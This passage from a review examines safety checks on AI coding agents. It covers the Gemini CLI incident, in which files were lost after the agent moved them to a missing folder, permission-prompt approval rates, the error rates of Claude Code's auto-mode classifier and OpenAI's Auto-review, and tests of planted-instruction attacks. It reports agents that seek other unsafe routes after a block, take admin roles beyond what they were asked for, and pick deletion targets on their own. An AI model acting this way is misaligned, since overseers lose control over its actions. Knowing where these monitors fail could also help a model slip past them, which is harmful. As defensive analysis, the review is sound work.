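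In their 2026 review, Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of the 94 per cent and 5 per cent figures Very Low because no independent study had reproduced them. They also attribute the low safe success to agents looking for another unsafe route after a block, but this can't be the main reason, because agents that were never blocked did no better. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), no agent switched to a different unsafe tool call in 31 revisions after safety feedback, although with so few revisions the true rate could be as high as about 9 per cent.

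A checker could also propose a correction. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument value and had a program search for a similar call that the policy allows. In 88 cases, the program found such a call and proved that it complied, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of these, the correction redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, but in 22 of the 88 cases they later made the same change on their own. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66.

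## Checks and failures in deployed coding agents

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the existing files into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Afterwards he could find neither the new folder nor his files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates this to 21 July.

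WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) sets out the sequence, based on Gupta's own write-up.

1. The agent replied that it couldn't rename a folder it was inside. It proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files.
2. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `*` means every file in the current folder and `..` means the folder one level up.
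4. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent searched for the files in a folder that had never existed, then told him that it had lost his data.

According to Gupta, `move` treats the name of a missing folder as a new file name. The command would then have renamed each file "anuraag_xyz project", overwriting the one before it. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, a summary of a Mashable report, repeats this account and adds that Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment.

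There are reasons to doubt that the files were overwritten. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI for the analysis. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by the site frontpage, one reader objected that `move` does not put several files into one. Another pointed out that the agent's output showed no surviving file with the new name. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file unless it is run from a batch script. Microsoft says that if the target folder is missing, `Move-Item`, a similar command in the Windows shell PowerShell, renames the first file to the folder's name and then reports an error.

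It is therefore unclear where the files went. Even the failure of `mkdir` is partly an inference, since the agent wrote only that the command had "likely failed silently". But in all the accounts, the agent moved files to the folder without first checking whether it existed.

### Which checks would have stopped the move

The `mkdir` command was sensible, and there was no good reason for a check to block it, since the folder wasn't supposed to exist yet. A checker that reviewed both commands before either had run would probably have approved them, because the first should have created the folder the second needed. A check could have detected the fault only after `mkdir` had run.

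| Check | Effect on `mkdir` | Effect on `move` |
|---|---|---|
| Program and flag tests | Allow | Allow |
| Reading the state back after each step | Allow, then report that the folder is missing | The agent learns of the problem before it proposes the move |
| Testing that the destination exists | Allow | Block |
| Asking the user for permission | Probably allow | Probably allow, since the user asked for it |
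| Judging whether the user authorised the action | Probably allow | Probably allow, for the same reason |

Reading the state back and testing the destination both check whether the same folder exists, so either would have been enough. The easiest way to check the result of a command is to see whether its exit status is zero. If `mkdir` really failed without reporting an error, an exit status check would have missed it, and the agent would have needed to list the parent folder.

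Ending the destination folder's name with a backslash could also have helped. When one reader in the Hacker News discussion tried this with a missing folder, Windows gave a path-not-found error and moved nothing. Moving one file first and checking that it was in the new folder would have limited any loss to that file.

A user of Cursor, another coding agent, described a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent's script gave about 883 files the same name, so they overwrote one another. In this case a check could have caught the fault by working out all the new names before the script ran and blocking it if any two matched.

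### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

The oldest check in coding agents is the permission prompt, which shows the user a proposed command and waits for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. By August they accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

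A high approval rate limits how many bad commands users can be catching, but it doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are fine. A user who approves 97 per cent of 1,000 commands rejects 30. If 50 of the 1,000 were wrong, the user caught at most 30 of them, or 60 per cent. If only 5 were wrong, the user might have caught them all. To tell these cases apart, someone has to plant bad commands and count how many of them users reject.

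Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people would reject a clearly dangerous command. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw an approval prompt that showed such a command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than real users would, but that doesn't as easily explain why they rejected fewer commands later in a session.

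People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, though some users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds.

Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

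The prompt is also weak against hallucinated actions because it shows the command but not the interface state. Gupta's `move` command named the folder he had asked for, so he would have had to open the parent folder to find the mistake. The 13.6 per cent catch rate is for commands that were meant to look dangerous, and people might catch a smaller share of commands that look right.

### What auto mode reads and when it runs

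Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic extended it to most of its other Claude apps in the autumn.

Read-only tools, such as file searches, run without the classifier, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. The classifier checks most other actions before they run, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

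In the version Anthropic described in March, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. The first answered with a single token, yes or no, and had instructions to block when in doubt. If it flagged an action, the second stage reviewed the same material and reasoned before deciding. A blocked agent gets the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

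The classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools returned. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It left out tool results because they may contain text that an attacker planted. In tests, including both also made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

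This design makes hallucinated actions harder to catch. If an agent proposes to delete job abc123, which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up, because it doesn't see tool results. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness and accepts it in exchange for better protection against planted instructions.

Auto mode's classifier may block a deletion because its rules treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched for jobs and tried to delete the one with the closest name. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the job might belong to someone else. The same rule would block an invented job number, but also a correct one that the agent had looked up.

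### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions.

| Sample | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

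The second stage removed about 810 of the first stage's 850 false alarms, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent gives an agent that makes 100 harmless calls a 33 per cent chance of at least one wrong block. The agent usually needs only one retry after such a block.

The 17 per cent miss rate comes from the most realistic set of dangerous actions, which is also the smallest. About 9 of the 52 actions were missed, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 9 to 30 per cent. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

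The August figures come from different tests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of human testers, or 89 per cent. People caught only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Auto mode missed 12 per cent of these at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Neither result shows how much the 17 per cent figure has changed, because clearly dangerous commands and deliberate attacks differ from cases where an agent oversteps on its own.

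Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Results can be much worse on ambiguous cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of 128 ambiguous scenarios in server management and software releases, in which auto mode had a false negative rate of 81 per cent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

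### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions inside the sandbox don't need review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a second agent that can take the user's place when Codex asks to go beyond the sandbox's limits. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and may approve even a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorised it.

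In internal traffic from March 2026, OpenAI found that Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of requests to leave the sandbox. Across all actions, including those that never needed review, 99.93 per cent went ahead. These figures imply that about 8 per cent of actions were reviewed.

OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with users' approvals of the same requests. If those approvals were all correct, the false positive rate on reviewed actions was 0.9 per cent. But if Codex users approve prompts as readily as the testers in Anthropic's study did, some of the refusals counted as false positives may have been correct.

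Vaughan (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, gives OpenAI's recall as 90.3 per cent for actions that went too far and 99.3 per cent for planted instructions. OpenAI measured the first figure on synthetic cases, so it can't be compared directly with the 83 per cent recall implied by Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate on real cases.

The only direct comparison of auto mode and Auto-review covers planted instructions. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The classifier can't account for much of Claude's result, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

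Google and Microsoft don't appear to have published comparable error rates for their coding agents.

### Wrong facts and missing permission

An agent can be wrong about the facts while doing what the user asked, or have the facts right and exceed its permission.

| Case | Facts correct? | User authorised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI moves files to a missing folder | No | Yes |
| An agent asked for read-only access to billing chooses a role with full administrative control | Apparently | No |
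| An agent told to "cancel my job" picks the closest name | Unknown | No |

In the second case, which occurred inside Anthropic, auto mode blocked the action. The block would be right even if everything about that role were real.

Most of the published rates measure whether a checker catches actions like this one, or attacks. Anthropic says it also tuned auto mode for honest mistakes, such as an agent taking a shared resource for a test copy. An action based on such a false belief about the environment may be a hallucinated one. But Anthropic doesn't report a separate rate for these mistakes, and neither it nor OpenAI appears to have published a catch rate for hallucinated actions. The 83 and 90.3 per cent figures can't be used as that rate, because a checker may be good at recognising a forbidden deletion but unable to tell whether a folder exists.

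Auto mode has since gained some access to the interface state. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in Git, the version-control program, the classifier now receives information about which files have uncommitted changes. It can therefore stop an agent that wrongly believes there is nothing to lose. It also receives information about whether an upload's destination is public or private. Anthropic hasn't published how many errors these lookups catch, and it doesn't mention a general test for missing folders, which Gupta's `move` command needed.
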